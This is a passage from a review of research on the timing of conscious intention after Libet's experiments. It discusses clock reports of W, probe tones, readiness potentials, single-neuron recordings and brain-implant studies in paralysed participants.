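People may also be wrong about whether they made a decision, as Kühn and Brass (2009) found in *Retrospective construction of the judgement of free choice*. In three-quarters of their trials, participants pressed one of two buttons as soon as they saw a figure on the screen, with the index or middle finger depending on the figure. In one-eighth of the trials, the figure changed colour, which meant that they should not press. In the remaining eighth, a change to a different colour meant that they should decide for themselves whether to press. After these decision trials, participants said whether they had been able to decide or the signal had come too late to stop the movement.

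Making a new decision takes time, so a press that followed one should have been slow. But the presses that participants said they had decided on fell into two groups, one slow and one about as fast as presses in ordinary trials. The fast presses were probably already under way when the signal arrived, and participants had failed to stop them. In a second experiment, the number of mistaken claims to have decided depended on how much intention went into planning the action.

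The evidence is indirect because it relies on reaction times to identify presses that followed no new decision. Participants had intended to press when the figure appeared, and the fast presses carried out that intention. They were wrong only about having decided again after the colour changed. This supports the idea that people sometimes infer a decision from an action, but it does not show that they act without any intention.

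### Evidence that W is more than an inference

Paying attention to the intention seems to keep later events from shifting W. Patrick Haggard and Jonathan Cole (2007) used intentional binding, an effect in which people judge a voluntary action and a tone it causes to be closer together than they are. Binding shifted the reported time of the action towards the tone, but, as Triggiani and colleagues report, it did not shift W when participants knew in advance that they would time the intention. When participants learned only afterwards which event to time, they gave about the same time for the intention, the movement and the tone.

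This is hard to reconcile with the beep experiments, where participants also knew what they would have to report. In the studies by Banks and Isham and by Rigoni and colleagues, the beep was presented as the moment of the press, whereas Haggard and Cole's tone was a separate event. This difference cannot explain Matute and colleagues' result, since their tone shifted the reported decision even when it came half a second after the press. But without a tone, their participants reported deciding only 16 ms before the time at which other participants reported pressing, a difference small enough to be chance, so they may not have been attending to a separate experience of deciding.

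Reported intention times (W) also depend on what people have to decide before moving. Triggiani and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Walsh and co-authors with 14 participants. In some blocks, participants pressed a key on every trial, and W averaged −283 ms. In others, they were free to cancel the press at the last moment, and W averaged −408 ms. An inference from the press alone would not explain this 125 ms difference, because the presses were of the same kind.

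In 2015, Douglas and colleagues passed a weak electric current through the scalp over one of three brain areas before and around a task in which people moved at will. Stimulating the left primary motor cortex or the left angular gyrus, a region of the parietal cortex, made W 60 to 70 ms earlier than sham stimulation did, but did not change M. Stimulating the supplementary motor area had no effect. If people calculated W by subtracting a fixed interval from M, W could not have changed while M stayed the same. The team concluded that the process behind conscious intention "spans seconds around movement commencement" (quoted in Bownds, 2015, *Modulating movement intention and the extended present with tDCS*).

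In 2018, Schurger proposed a more specific account of how brain activity before the movement could produce W. In this account, the accumulator has two thresholds. People become aware that they are about to move when activity crosses the lower one, and they move when it crosses the higher one.

This account can explain why W varies with waiting time. Suppose, for simplicity, that activity climbs in a straight line and that the warning threshold is at 98 per cent of the movement threshold. If the climb takes 5 seconds, the last 2 per cent takes 100 ms, so the warning comes 100 ms before activity reaches the movement threshold. If it takes 10 seconds, the warning comes 200 ms before. A slower climb therefore means both a longer wait and earlier awareness, and Schurger found that people reported an earlier W when they had waited longer. Brass and colleagues cite his study as evidence that W is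 related to the formation of the intention.

These results could still fit the view that W is entirely inferred if the assumed gap between intention and movement varies. A person who remembers a long wait, or a difficult choice about whether to press, may assume that they had the intention for longer. This is plausible for Schurger's and Walsh's findings. It seems less plausible for Douglas's, since participants had no obvious reason to assume a longer gap after stimulation of the motor cortex. And if the gap depends on the state of the motor cortex before the movement, W carries some information about what happened before the movement, which contradicts the simple hypothesis.

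### Differences between groups of people

W also differs between groups of people. In a 2016 study by Lush and colleagues, the people hardest to hypnotise reported a W of about −100 ms, those in the middle about −70 ms, and the most hypnotisable an even later time. Experienced meditators reported about −150 ms, earlier than non-meditators.

The researchers had predicted this pattern from the cold control theory of hypnosis. According to this theory, a hypnotised person who raises an arm on suggestion does so intentionally, but has an inaccurate thought about that intention and so experiences the movement as involuntary. Highly hypnotisable people should therefore have poor access to their intentions in general. Meditators should have better access, because mindfulness meditation involves practice in noticing intentions.

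The results fit the theory, but at least three differences between the groups could produce them:

- The intention itself forms earlier before the movement in some people than in others.
- The intention forms at the same time in everyone, but some people become aware of it sooner.
- Awareness comes at the same time in everyone, but people with a vaguer sense of it rely more on the movement when they report it, which pulls W closer to the movement.

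Triggiani and colleagues doubt for this reason that W can show when an intention occurred. Lush and Dienes likewise note that differences in the experience of time may come from the process that keeps time or from the higher-order processes that give people access to it. The same ambiguity affects findings on impulsiveness. In two studies, one with 72 participants, more impulsive people reported a later W or a shorter interval between W and M, but a study of 19 people found no relation.

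The delayed beep could help tell these explanations apart. If highly hypnotisable people rely more on the movement when they report W, a beep 60 ms late should shift their W more than other people's. If they become aware of the intention later but time it equally well, the beep should shift everyone's W by the same amount. Differences between the groups in how precisely they time the press could confuse the result, so the experimenters would also need to measure how far the beep shifts M in each group.

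### Awareness without a reliable date

According to Matute and colleagues, Banks and Isham concluded that the action began largely unconsciously and that people inferred the time of their decision. There is good evidence for the inference, at least for part of W. But this doesn't show that the action began unconsciously, because people who infer the time of an intention may still have been conscious of it before moving.

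Inferring W after the movement also weakens Libet's argument, which holds only if the error in W is smaller than the gap between the RP and W. Brass and colleagues doubt that later events could explain that gap, because the experiments shifted W only slightly. But the delays were small too, and a beep that is 60 ms late could hardly have moved W by 340 ms, even if W were entirely inferred. The small shifts therefore don't limit how far W could be from the time of awareness. If people place W at an assumed interval before the movement, they might give the same answer whether they became aware of the intention 600 ms before moving, 50 ms before or not at all.

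Opponents of Libet's conclusion face the same difficulty. Their argument that awareness comes before people are committed to moving requires the reported intention time, W, to be accurate to within a few tens of milliseconds, and a late beep alone can shift it by that much. Researchers can get an estimate that doesn't use the movement by interrupting people before they act and asking whether they have an intention at that moment. In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, people interrupted this way reported intentions from about one second before the expected action.

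## Asking about intentions before the movement happens

The probe method interrupts people at an unexpected moment, usually with a short tone, and has them respond according to what is on their mind right then. They don't have to remember a time, because the equipment records when the tone sounded.

Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett introduced the method in 2008. Their participants moved whenever they liked, at intervals of roughly 5 to 10 seconds, without planning the movements or keeping track of time. Tones sounded at irregular intervals of 3 to 20 seconds. If a tone came when participants were already thinking of moving, they had to cancel the movement. Otherwise they had to ignore it.

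### How missing movements give a time

A cancelled movement has no onset, so nobody can measure how long before it the tone sounded. Matsuhashi and Hallett therefore looked at the tones that came before completed movements. If people ignored every tone, tones would be equally common at every interval before a movement. When people follow the instruction, a tone that sounds while they are thinking of moving is not followed by a movement, so it isn't counted.

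Suppose that 10 tones would fall in every 100 ms before the movements if nobody cancelled. The thought of moving always arises 1.4 seconds before the movement, and people can no longer stop in the last 130 ms. The record would look like this:

| Time before the movement | Tones if nobody cancelled | Tones left in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 2.0 s | 40 | 40 |
| 2.0 to 1.6 s | 40 | 40 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | 40 | 20 |
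| 1.2 to 0.8 s | 40 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.4 s | 40 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0 s | 40 | 13 |

A researcher can work out both times from these counts alone. Half of the tones between 1.6 and 1.2 seconds before the movement are missing, so the thought arises halfway through that slot, at −1.4 seconds. The 13 tones in the last slot sounded when people were already thinking of moving but could no longer stop. At 10 tones per 100 ms, they cover the last 130 ms.

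In real data, the timing of the thought varies across trials and people sometimes break the rule, so the gap has sloping sides. The researcher has to choose a point on the slope as the start of the gap. A good estimate for one person takes about 300 trials and gives a single time for all of them, whereas the clock gives a W for every movement.

Matsuhashi and Hallett's participants began to think of moving at −1.42 seconds on average, and their last chance to cancel came at −130 ms. The thought came about 1.3 seconds earlier than the average W in the pooled clock studies (−122 ms). But the RP still began 750 ms before the thought, at −2.17 seconds. That lead is longer than the 480 ms in the pooled clock studies because the RP began unusually early in this experiment.

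*Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2016) compared the methods directly by having the same 12 people do both tasks. Awareness came 2 seconds earlier when measured with the probes than with the clock, at about the same time as the start of the RP. On average, awareness measured with the probes preceded the LRP by 1.41 seconds and the RP preceded the LRP by 0.80 seconds, which implies that awareness came roughly 0.6 seconds before the RP. Because there were so few participants, the researchers treated awareness and RP onset as simultaneous.

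### Whether the tone disturbs what it measures

An unexpected tone might hurry people into moving, put them off moving or make them think of moving when they otherwise would not have. Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2019), in *Probing for Intentions*, tested for such effects with 16 people, who did 100 trials in each of four conditions:

- They pressed a button whenever they liked.
- They did the same while tones sounded, which they had to ignore.
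- They heard no tones, but watched for the urge to press and rated after each press how vivid their intention had been. This imitated the constant self-observation that the clock requires.
- They did the full probe task, cancelling the press if a tone came when they intended to make it.

In the probe task, tones were reliably missing from the record between 1.4 and 0.65 seconds before the press. When people only had to ignore the tones, the number of tones dipped slightly, which could have been chance. This comparison matters because tones that merely distracted people and delayed their next press would also leave few tones shortly before presses. Awareness may have begun earlier than 1.4 seconds on some trials, because that figure marks the earliest 150 ms slot in which the loss of tones was large enough to pass a strict statistical test.

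The tones did affect when people pressed. They waited 7.2 seconds on average in both conditions with tones, compared with 7.5 seconds when they simply pressed. They may have timed their presses to the tones, most of which came shortly before they would usually press, or hurried to avoid having to cancel. Selection explains part of the difference in the probe task, because a slow press leaves more time for a tone to come first and is therefore more likely to be cancelled and left out of the average.

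Verbaarschot and her colleagues found no sign that the tones sped up or delayed the RP. The RP was smallest when people heard no tones but had to watch their own intentions on every trial. Constant self-observation may therefore disturb the RP more than an occasional tone does.

A bigger worry is that people found the judgement hard to make. Of 12 participants who answered a questionnaire, nine said it was difficult, at least sometimes, to tell whether they had been intending to press when the tone sounded. The team excluded the data of two people who had cancelled whenever they expected a tone, whatever they intended. In the condition with ratings, people described their intention as vivid and conscious in 45 per cent of trials and as a vague feeling of wanting in 34 per cent. In the other 21 per cent, they said they had pressed without thinking about it.

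The method also assumes that people can check their state of mind instantly. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) consider what happens if the check takes 300 ms. If a tone sounds 1.4 seconds before the press would have come, the person reaches an answer 1.1 seconds before it. If the intention arose in between, they cancel the press, and the researcher dates awareness 300 ms too early.

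This error cannot explain the whole difference from the clock, because the check would have to take about 1.3 seconds. The end of the gap gives a rough idea of how long it takes. In the game where people had to stop whenever a light turned red, they could do so until about 200 ms before movement onset. In the 2019 probe task, people first had to consult their state of mind, and presses began to slip through about 500 ms before the button press, or roughly 420 ms before muscle activity. The difference suggests that the check takes about 200 ms. Matsuhashi and Hallett's limit is much later, at −130 ms, and leaves almost no time for a check.

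The inference also depends on the interruption not changing the process that produces the movement. The gap is the period before completed movements when tones are missing, and the researcher assumes that the cancelled movements were on the same schedule. That assumption fails if people start preparing afresh after each tone, or hurry because a tone might come.

### Brain activity before people say they were preparing

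If people are already aware of an intention when a probe arrives, their brain activity before the probe should differ from when they have none. Parés-Pujolràs, Kim and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Latent awareness*. Participants watched a stream of letters and pressed a key whenever they liked. When an occasional orange letter appeared, they had to press immediately if they were already preparing to move, and otherwise carry on as before. An RP-like drift came before the orange letters that people responded to, but not before the others. The team therefore proposed that people have a latent awareness of preparing to move, which they can report if prompted to check but might not notice otherwise.

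Alternatively, a person who pressed quickly after an orange letter may have been about to press anyway, and the letter may have come too late to make any difference. An RP would precede such presses whatever the person was aware of.

Gavenas and colleagues separated the two cases by reversing the instruction. The 24 students in the study pressed the space bar whenever they felt like it after waiting about 3 seconds. If a tone sounded first, they had to stop even if they were already preparing to move, and then say whether they had been. In 24 per cent of trials with a tone, they failed to stop, meaning they pressed within 200 ms of it. In 27 per cent they stopped and said they had been preparing, in 40 per cent they stopped and said they had not, and in the rest they were unsure.

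An RP-like drift preceded the failures to stop, but the EEG just before the tone was the same whether people then answered yes or no. The data were 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. The drift reappeared before "yes" when the team deliberately mixed in the failures to stop, which the orange-letter task could not separate from the yes answers. Two of the researchers behind the orange-letter task reached the same conclusion about the RP in Parés-Pujolràs, Matić and Haggard (2023), *Feeling ready*. According to Gavenas and colleagues, participants in that study reported with the hand they were not using for the self-paced movements, and the RP no longer differed between reports.

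These results undermine the claim that people gain access to their intention when the RP begins, but they don't show that the answers were guesses. In the 2025 experiment, people were more likely to say they had been preparing when the tone came later in the trial. This fits genuine insight, but it also fits people reasoning that after four seconds of waiting they must have been about to press. Low-frequency beta activity over the motor cortex, a rhythm that weakens before movements, was already weaker before the tone when people answered yes. That difference was significant in the team's main analysis, but a Bayesian comparison was inconclusive.

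In *What we think before a voluntary movement* (2013), Schneider, Hallett and two colleagues used a computer to predict movements from the EEG in real time, and asked participants what they were thinking about when it predicted one. In about 30 per cent of cases, participants were not thinking about moving.

Some of these cases must have been false alarms, with no movement coming, but the false-alarm rate was only about 15 per cent. Even if people were thinking of something else in every false alarm, that leaves about 15 predictions in 100 where a movement was coming and the person was thinking of something else. So preparation can go on while a person isn't thinking about moving. But because the question interrupts the person, no one can check whether a particular prediction was right, and the estimate relies on the false-alarm rate from trials without a question. Someone who was thinking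 of something else when the question came may also have thought about moving a second earlier.

The other 70 per cent are just as informative about the clock. Gavenas and his co-authors note that a similar system, which several of the 2013 researchers had built in 2011, predicted movements 0.62 seconds ahead on average. If the 2013 predictions came equally early, people were usually thinking of moving around half a second before the average W.

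### Why probes give earlier times than the clock

One explanation for the gap of more than a second is that an intention builds up gradually and people can notice it early if asked. With the clock, people have to choose one moment and treat the intention as absent before it. Guggisberg and Mottaz argue this in *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* and describe an experiment by Fahle and colleagues in which participants moved a joystick to show how inclined they were to act. The participants reported becoming conscious of their decisions much earlier than when they had to give a single time.

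In the typing experiment in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, people typed one word after another, and a probe between words asked whether they intended to type the next. The proportion of yes answers rose gradually as the probe came closer to the expected start of the next word, reaching one half at −1.08 seconds (95 per cent confidence interval −1.77 to −0.40). The proportion could rise this smoothly even if each intention switched on abruptly, as long as the switch came at different times on different trials.

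The probe and the clock may also measure different things. Someone who thinks "I'll press in a moment" has a distal intention, even if the moment is only a second away, and would reasonably cancel when a tone sounds. If asked when they first wanted to press, the same person may give the later time when they felt like pressing right then.

People can use the clock to report an early intention when they clearly have one. In a 2014 experiment that Triggiani and colleagues describe, 22 people formed an intention and then waited one revolution of the clock before pressing. On average, they reported the intention as occurring 2,558 ms before they moved, compared with 58 ms when they acted on it at once. This is weak evidence of their accuracy, because the clock looked the same after a full revolution as when they formed the intention. But it shows that the clock does not force every report into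 the last fraction of a second before movement.

In their own account, Guggisberg and Mottaz distinguish two levels of consciousness. Someone absorbed in a film is conscious of it throughout, but only occasionally thinks "I am watching a film". Similarly, people may consciously experience an intention for some time before they notice that they have it. Guggisberg and Mottaz call this noticing meta-consciousness. On their view, W is the time of the noticing, and people are aware of the intention itself earlier.

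Their evidence is that judging when an intention arose engages parts of the brain that forming one does not, especially the angular gyri in the parietal lobes. Patients with damage there could still make decisions but had difficulty saying when they had made them. The evidence is mixed, since Triggiani and his co-authors list one study in which W was later after parietal damage and another in which it was unchanged. Answering a probe also requires meta-consciousness, because people have to examine their own state to say whether they intend to move. They do this with the clock too, but the probe prompts them to do it sooner.

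The probe itself may therefore produce the awareness. A person asked whether their shoes are tight may notice a pressure they had not felt before. A tone could likewise draw attention to a vague readiness to move, which the person then calls an intention. Verbaarschot's team reasoned that if tones created awareness, people would cancel after almost every tone, but they cancelled after only 20 per cent of them. So a tone does not always make people feel an intention, but it may do so when some preparation is already under way. The team suggested that probes make it easier to become aware of an intention from about −1.4 seconds.

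Gavenas and his co-authors simulated the accumulator model to explore how people might arrive at such an answer. They supposed that people judge whether they were preparing to move either by the level of activity when the tone sounds or by whether activity rises in the next 200 ms. If people judged by the level, the EEG before "yes" and "no" answers should differ, but the experiment found no such difference. If they judged by the rise, there should be almost no difference, because in the accumulator the next random fluctuations barely depend on the previous ones. If people do judge by the rise, a "yes" reflects what happened after the tone and does not show that they had an intention before it.

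The simulations do not establish that people answer this way. Answers based on a signal unrelated to the RP would produce the same pattern, and the three researchers think this explanation is more likely, given the difference in beta activity. Even then, people could have access to the state of their motor cortex when a tone prompts them to consult it, without having been aware of it beforehand.

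The probe results do show that W is not the earliest moment at which people can tell that they may be about to move. This weakens premise 2, which treats W as the time of awareness, but it does not reverse Libet's order, because the RP still began first in Matsuhashi and Hallett's data. The evidence on stopping and prediction suggests that people become committed to moving only in the last 100 to 250 ms. If so, a thought of moving that occurs 1.4 seconds beforehand comes more than a second before the commitment, while the person can still cancel the movement, so it cannot be awareness of a final decision.

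## Which brain signals vary with the reported time

Several brain events come before W, and the order alone does not show which of them, if any, produces awareness of the intention. But their timing varies from trial to trial. If a signal produces awareness, awareness should come earlier on trials when the signal comes earlier. The philosopher John Stuart Mill described this approach in 1843 and called it the method of concomitant variations.

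### What covariation can rule out

Researchers measure how long before the movement the signal and the reported time (W) each occur. If the signal marks the decision to move, an earlier signal should go with an earlier W whether the signal causes the awareness of deciding, shares a cause with it, or is the same event. The two should not go together if people reconstruct W after moving, because W then depends on the movement and not on when the decision occurred.

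A positive result therefore counts against the idea that people infer W entirely from the movement, but neither the result nor the strength of the correlation shows whether awareness helps to cause the movement. In the worked example with clock errors of 100 ms, the correlation is 0.31 in a chain and 0.57 under a common cause, but these figures depend on how much each step varies, which nobody has measured.

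If a brain signal does not vary with the reported time (W), the signal may have nothing to do with awareness, the reports may be too noisy to reveal a relation, or participants may be reconstructing W. None of these explanations would show that awareness has no effect on the movement, because the test concerns only what produces awareness.

### Readiness potentials on trials with early and late W

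Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer ran this test in 1999 with eight people. Participants watched a Libet clock and pressed a key with the left or right index finger. In some blocks the experimenters fixed the hand, and in others participants chose it on each trial. Participants reported W as the time when they had first begun to prepare the movement.

The choice of hand allowed Haggard and Eimer to measure the LRP as well as the RP. The LRP appears only once the brain has selected a hand, so it marks the point where preparing to move becomes preparing a particular movement.

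Ideally, the experimenters would have used the onset of each signal to predict W on every trial. Haggard and Libet explain that the signals are too weak for that, so the experimenters instead split each person's trials at the median W into an early half and a late half, and compared signal onsets in the averaged EEG for each half. On trials with an early W (−530 ms on average), the LRP began at −906 ms. On trials with a late W (−179 ms), it began at −713 ms. The RP, by contrast, seemed to start later when W was early.

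Haggard and Eimer concluded that the RP cannot cause awareness but that the LRP could. On this view, people become aware of an intention only after the brain has selected a specific movement. W was also almost the same whether participants chose the hand (−353 ms) or not (−355 ms). If awareness came before the selection, choosing the hand should have made W earlier.

The conclusion about the RP is the weaker of the two. The RP had already begun when their recordings started, 2.6 seconds before the key press, so they could not date its onset. Instead, they compared its average size in the window from −1,000 to −500 ms, and the difference they found could have been due to chance. The accumulator model also gives a reason not to expect any relation to the reported time, since nothing in particular happens on a single trial when the average RP starts to climb.

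If the LRP is the relevant signal, the gap between brain activity and awareness is smaller, but brain activity still comes first. Haggard calculates that awareness could come before the LRP only if W were about 500 ms too late. He doubts that errors in reading the clock could be so large, but suggests that an intention may extend over time and that people may report its centre, much as listeners tend to hear a speech sound as occurring near its centre and not at its physical start. The beginning of the intention could then come before the LRP.

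### A failed replication and the effect of noisy reports

The LRP result came from only eight participants. Schlegel, Alexander and colleagues (2013), in *Barking up the wrong free*, point out that two of the eight produced most of the effect, and that it would not have been statistically significant without either of those two. The team repeated the experiment with the same instructions and analysed data from 20 people.

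| Times relative to the key press | Haggard and Eimer | Schlegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 8 | 20 |
| W, early half of trials | −530 ms | −307 ms |
| W, late half of trials | −179 ms | −86 ms |
| LRP onset, early half | −906 ms | −719 ms |
| LRP onset, late half | −713 ms | −851 ms |

In the replication, the LRP began 132 ms later on trials with an early W, the reverse of the original result, but the difference was well within chance. The team also tried two other definitions of LRP onset and a statistical method designed for noisy recordings. None of the six within-participant comparisons showed a relation with W. The RP was nearly the same size whether W was early or late (−6.65 and −6.68 microvolts). Schlegel and colleagues concluded that neither signal reflects the cause of the experience of willing, but they added that there would also be no relation if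 W were very noisy or arbitrary.

In the replication, the average W differed by 221 ms between the early and late halves of the trials. Splitting a bell-shaped set of values at the median gives two halves whose averages lie about 1.6 standard deviations (SDs) apart, so a typical participant's W had an SD of about 140 ms. If clock readings of an urge are as noisy as readings of a sound (an SD of about 111 ms), only a little over a third of the variance in W reflects real differences in the time of awareness. The early half then contains many trials on which people read the clock too early, and the average time of awareness differs by only about 80 ms between the halves.

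So even if awareness always followed the LRP at a fixed delay, the experimenters should have expected an LRP difference of about 80 ms. The published statistics imply that their estimate had a standard error of about 150 ms, so the study could easily have missed a difference of that size. The estimate only just excludes the 193 ms that Haggard and Eimer found, and does not exclude it under one of the other definitions of onset.

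Splitting trials by W can also create a relation that has nothing to do with awareness. Both the LRP and W are measured back from the key press, so if a person presses more slowly on some trials, both appear earlier. Schlegel and colleagues suspect that this explains the one significant result among their six comparisons between participants, in which people with an earlier LRP also had an earlier W. Within one person the effect should be small, because the delay between muscle activity and the key press varies by only a few tens of milliseconds.

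Waiting time could produce a larger misleading correlation. People report an earlier W after a long wait, possibly only because they assume a longer gap between intention and movement. If brain activity also builds up more slowly on those trials, W and a brain signal would vary together even though the signal did not cause awareness.

The two experiments do not settle the role of the LRP. The positive result is fragile, and the experiment with the negative result could not have detected an effect of the expected size. Researchers could do better by recording signals strong enough to time on single trials, which requires electrodes inside the skull.

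### Single neurons in the medial frontal cortex

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where seizures start. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman used such electrodes to record from 12 patients doing Libet's task (*Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, 2011). They recorded 1,019 units, each a single neuron or a small group of neurons whose signals could not be separated. Of these, 760 were in the medial frontal cortex, which lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes and includes the supplementary motor area (SMA).

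On average, the patients reported feeling the urge to press (W) 193 ms before the key press. In the last 400 ms before W, 128 of the 760 frontal units (17 per cent) fired at a different rate than in the baseline period, 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before W. Slightly more of them slowed down than sped up. One second before W, 55 frontal units had changed their rate. In the temporal lobe, only 8 per cent of units changed.

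Averaged over trials, the firing rates rose or fell gradually. On single trials, some units did change gradually, but others switched abruptly at a different time on each trial, which can also produce a smooth average.

In the best-known result, a computer classifier using 256 units from the SMA could "predict" the coming decision with more than 80 per cent accuracy 700 ms before W. The classifier counted spikes in windows 400 ms wide, and Triggiani and colleagues put the time at 500 ms before W after correcting for this width.

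The procedure makes the result less striking than it sounds. Fried and colleagues explain in their supplement that the classifier learned to distinguish activity at a given time before W from activity between 2.5 and 2.1 seconds before W, so guessing would be right half the time. Every stretch of data came from a trial that ended with an urge, so the classifier never had to judge whether one was coming. The team also did not have 256 such units in any one patient, so it combined units from different patients into composite trials.

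In a second analysis, which comes closer to real prediction, the classifier moved through each trial in steps of 100 ms and signalled a decision once three out of four successive windows looked like activity near W. It found W to within a few hundred milliseconds. But to combine recordings from different patients, the team again lined them up at W, so the analysis used the time of the event it was meant to predict. Rusconi and Valleriani identified the same problem in studies of brain scans.

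These analyses do show that neurons in the medial frontal cortex change their firing well before people say they felt an urge. The alignment alone does not produce this change, because when the team replaced W with random times between the first turn of the clock and the key press, the classifier did little better than chance. Adding random errors of several hundred milliseconds to W also removed most of the effect, but errors of up to about 200 ms made little difference. Ordinary mistakes in reading the clock therefore would not undo the finding, but the finding also cannot show that W is accurate to within 200 ms.

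It is also unclear whether the neurons were related to the urge or to the movement. Fried and colleagues estimated when each unit's firing changed on single trials and compared this with the times of both events. The average correlation was 0.48 with W and 0.49 with the key press. These figures could hardly have differed, because the waits from the start of the trial varied by about three seconds, while the gap between W and the press varied by only about a quarter of a second.

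### Lining up neurons with the urge or with the movement

To separate the two, researchers have to use the small variations in the gap between W and the movement. In his exchange with Libet, Haggard proposed lining up the EEG with W instead of the movement and looking for a brain event at that time. Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit mechanisms of intention*, made a similar comparison with single neurons.

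The participants were two people with tetraplegia, N.S. and E.G.S., who had electrode arrays in the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that helps plan movements. At the start of each trial, a cue told the participant either to shrug a shoulder, which both could still do, or to try to squeeze a hand, which neither could. A clock then appeared. After at least one revolution, participants made the movement when they felt the urge to, and then reported when they had felt that urge. Electrodes over a shoulder muscle recorded when they shrugged.

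The activity rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before W. On single trials, the combined response of the neurons resembled the average, which suggests that a consistent build-up precedes each movement. The build-up also began earlier than the last 150 ms before movement, when Schurger and colleagues think the commitment to move occurs. But a consistent build-up is not necessarily a commitment, since people can still stop a movement while such activity is under way.

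The alignment test checks whether a neuron's activity is tied more closely to the movement or to W. If a neuron always starts firing 300 ms before the movement, its average response will be sharp when the trials are lined up at the movement and blurred when they are lined up at W, because the gap between W and the movement varies from trial to trial. A neuron tied to the urge will show the reverse pattern. For each neuron, Aflalo and colleagues calculated how well the average response described the individual trials under each alignment, then compared the difference with what they got when they assigned the two alignments at random.

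Some groups of neurons became active before W, some around W and some after it. In every group, the neurons' activity was either tied more closely to the movement than to W or showed no clear difference. The neurons with no clear difference had weaker signals, so the researchers thought a difference was harder to detect in them. They concluded that the early activity relates to producing the movement and not to awareness of the urge.

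This looks like evidence for a common cause, in which one process prepares the movement and a separate one produces awareness. It would be good evidence if people reported the time of awareness perfectly. In a causal chain whose steps vary independently, a signal that comes before awareness should be more tightly tied to awareness than to the movement, because the step from awareness to movement can only add variation. In the worked example, the SD of the delay from the decision is 60 ms for awareness and 80 ms for the movement.

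Reporting error can reverse this pattern. With a clock error of 100 ms, the delay from the decision to W has an SD of about 117 ms, so the signal fits the movement better even though awareness causes the movement. In a chain, this happens whenever the clock error exceeds the natural variation in the gap between awareness and the movement, which is 53 ms in the example. Muscle recordings time the movement with almost no error, so the comparison is biased towards the movement.

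Aflalo and colleagues anticipated this problem. To estimate the clock error, they had both participants use the clock to report when they heard a beep that came at a random time. They judged that such errors could not easily explain their result, but acknowledged that comparing clock reports with muscle recordings "complicates a definitive conclusion". If reports of urges are noisier than reports of beeps, the beep test also underestimates the error in reports of urges.

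The result is therefore only weak evidence for a common cause. It is stronger evidence that these neurons do not produce awareness, and the researchers suggest that other areas do, including lower parts of the parietal cortex. Even if they are right, the recorded neurons could receive signals from those areas, as a causal chain would require. Neurons in the primary motor cortex may be more closely tied to the urge. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025) reports responses there that coincide with the subjective onset of intention.

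### Choosing whether to take part

Aflalo and colleagues also traced the activity before W back through the trial and found that the neurons had already begun to respond when the cue announced which movement to make. Much of the later activity developed from this response. The rise before W may therefore be part of carrying out an earlier choice to do the task.

N.S. tested this idea in an opt-out version of the experiment. Before each cue, she decided whether to do the trial. She had to decide before a beep that came 1.5 seconds ahead of the cue, so that she chose without knowing which movement it would be. She failed to decide in time on only one of 286 trials and took part in about 65 per cent.

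When she had chosen to take part, the neurons responded to the cue, and their activity differed between the two movements. When she had opted out, this activity did not appear or quickly died away. The early activity therefore depended on her choice, and Aflalo and colleagues describe it as the process by which the brain turns a goal into a movement. They prefer "implicit" to "preconscious" because the activity follows a decision the person is aware of.

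This weakens the claim that the activity before W is an unconscious decision that the person only later discovers. Libet's participants likewise had a distal intention to move before any RP began. But the opt-out experiment does not show that N.S.'s awareness of her earlier choice stopped her from responding to the cue. She made the choice herself, so the brain activity that led her to opt out could have stopped the response without any contribution from awareness. The researchers could not detect her choice in the recordings before the cue, and the only evidence of when she made it is her own report. They suggest that other brain areas represent such choices.

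In another experiment, N.S. chose freely between a shrug and attempted movements of the thumb or index finger, and tried to move as soon as she had decided. Activity in the neurons began to predict her next movement at about the time of the current one. When the movements were far apart, this was more than 1.8 seconds before the next one. Aflalo and colleagues take this to mean that planning can be entirely implicit, because it began earlier than the last second or so before a movement. However, N.S. did not report when she became aware of each choice. Studies that interrupt people find thoughts of moving more than a second before the movement, so she may already have had some idea of her next choice.

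### Movements that an implant makes too early

The research began with a problem in a system the team had built to play a virtual piano by decoding finger movements from a participant's parietal neurons. Sometimes the participant felt that "the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it".

The recordings from the clock experiment suggest why. Immediately after the cue, activity moved towards the pattern that accompanies movement. It then stayed about halfway to the boundary where a standard decoder, trained to distinguish rest from movement, detects a movement. Small changes could therefore push it across too early. When the team ran such a decoder on the recordings, it often detected a shrug after the cue but before the reported urge. A better decoder, which treated planning as a separate state and took recent activity into account, detected movements at about the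 time the participant intended them.

The early key presses on the self-playing piano show that activity specific to a movement can exist before a person feels an urge to make it. This fits a causal chain, in which awareness of the urge helps produce the movement, as well as a common cause, in which brain activity produces the movement while awareness lags behind or never comes. The key presses don't settle which is right, because the decoder replaced the normal route from the brain to the muscles, and its designers determined how much activity was enough to press a key. The player had also decided to play the tune. In a person without an implant, the same activity might have led to a movement only after further steps, and awareness of the urge could be one of them.

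## Experiments that add or remove intention, awareness or movement

When a brain signal and the reported time of an intention (W) vary together, an unmeasured factor may be changing both. Experimenters can rule out most such explanations by changing one event on randomly chosen trials. The interventionist test requires changing only a person's awareness of the intention, without changing the decision, and checking whether the movement changes.

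Nobody has run that experiment. Researchers have instead removed the intention or the movement, and used electric currents to make people at rest feel an intention.

### Closing a paralysed hand with and without an intention

In a healthy person, experimenters can't easily remove the movement and keep the intention, or the reverse, but a spinal cord injury makes this possible. In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) studied a 27-year-old man who had lost the ability to move his hands after an injury eight years earlier. For more than five years, he had used an array of 96 electrodes implanted in the hand area of his primary motor cortex, the region that sends commands to the muscles. At the start of each of the 12 sessions, the team trained a decoder on his brain activity as he tried to open or close his right hand. When the decoder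 detected an attempt to close the hand, the equipment closed it by electrically stimulating his muscles.

The man held a ball and squeezed it whenever he felt the urge. A tone sounded 300 ms after each squeeze. He watched a Libet clock throughout, and a few seconds later he reported when he had intended to move, when he had moved or when he had heard the tone. He knew before each trial which of these times he would report.

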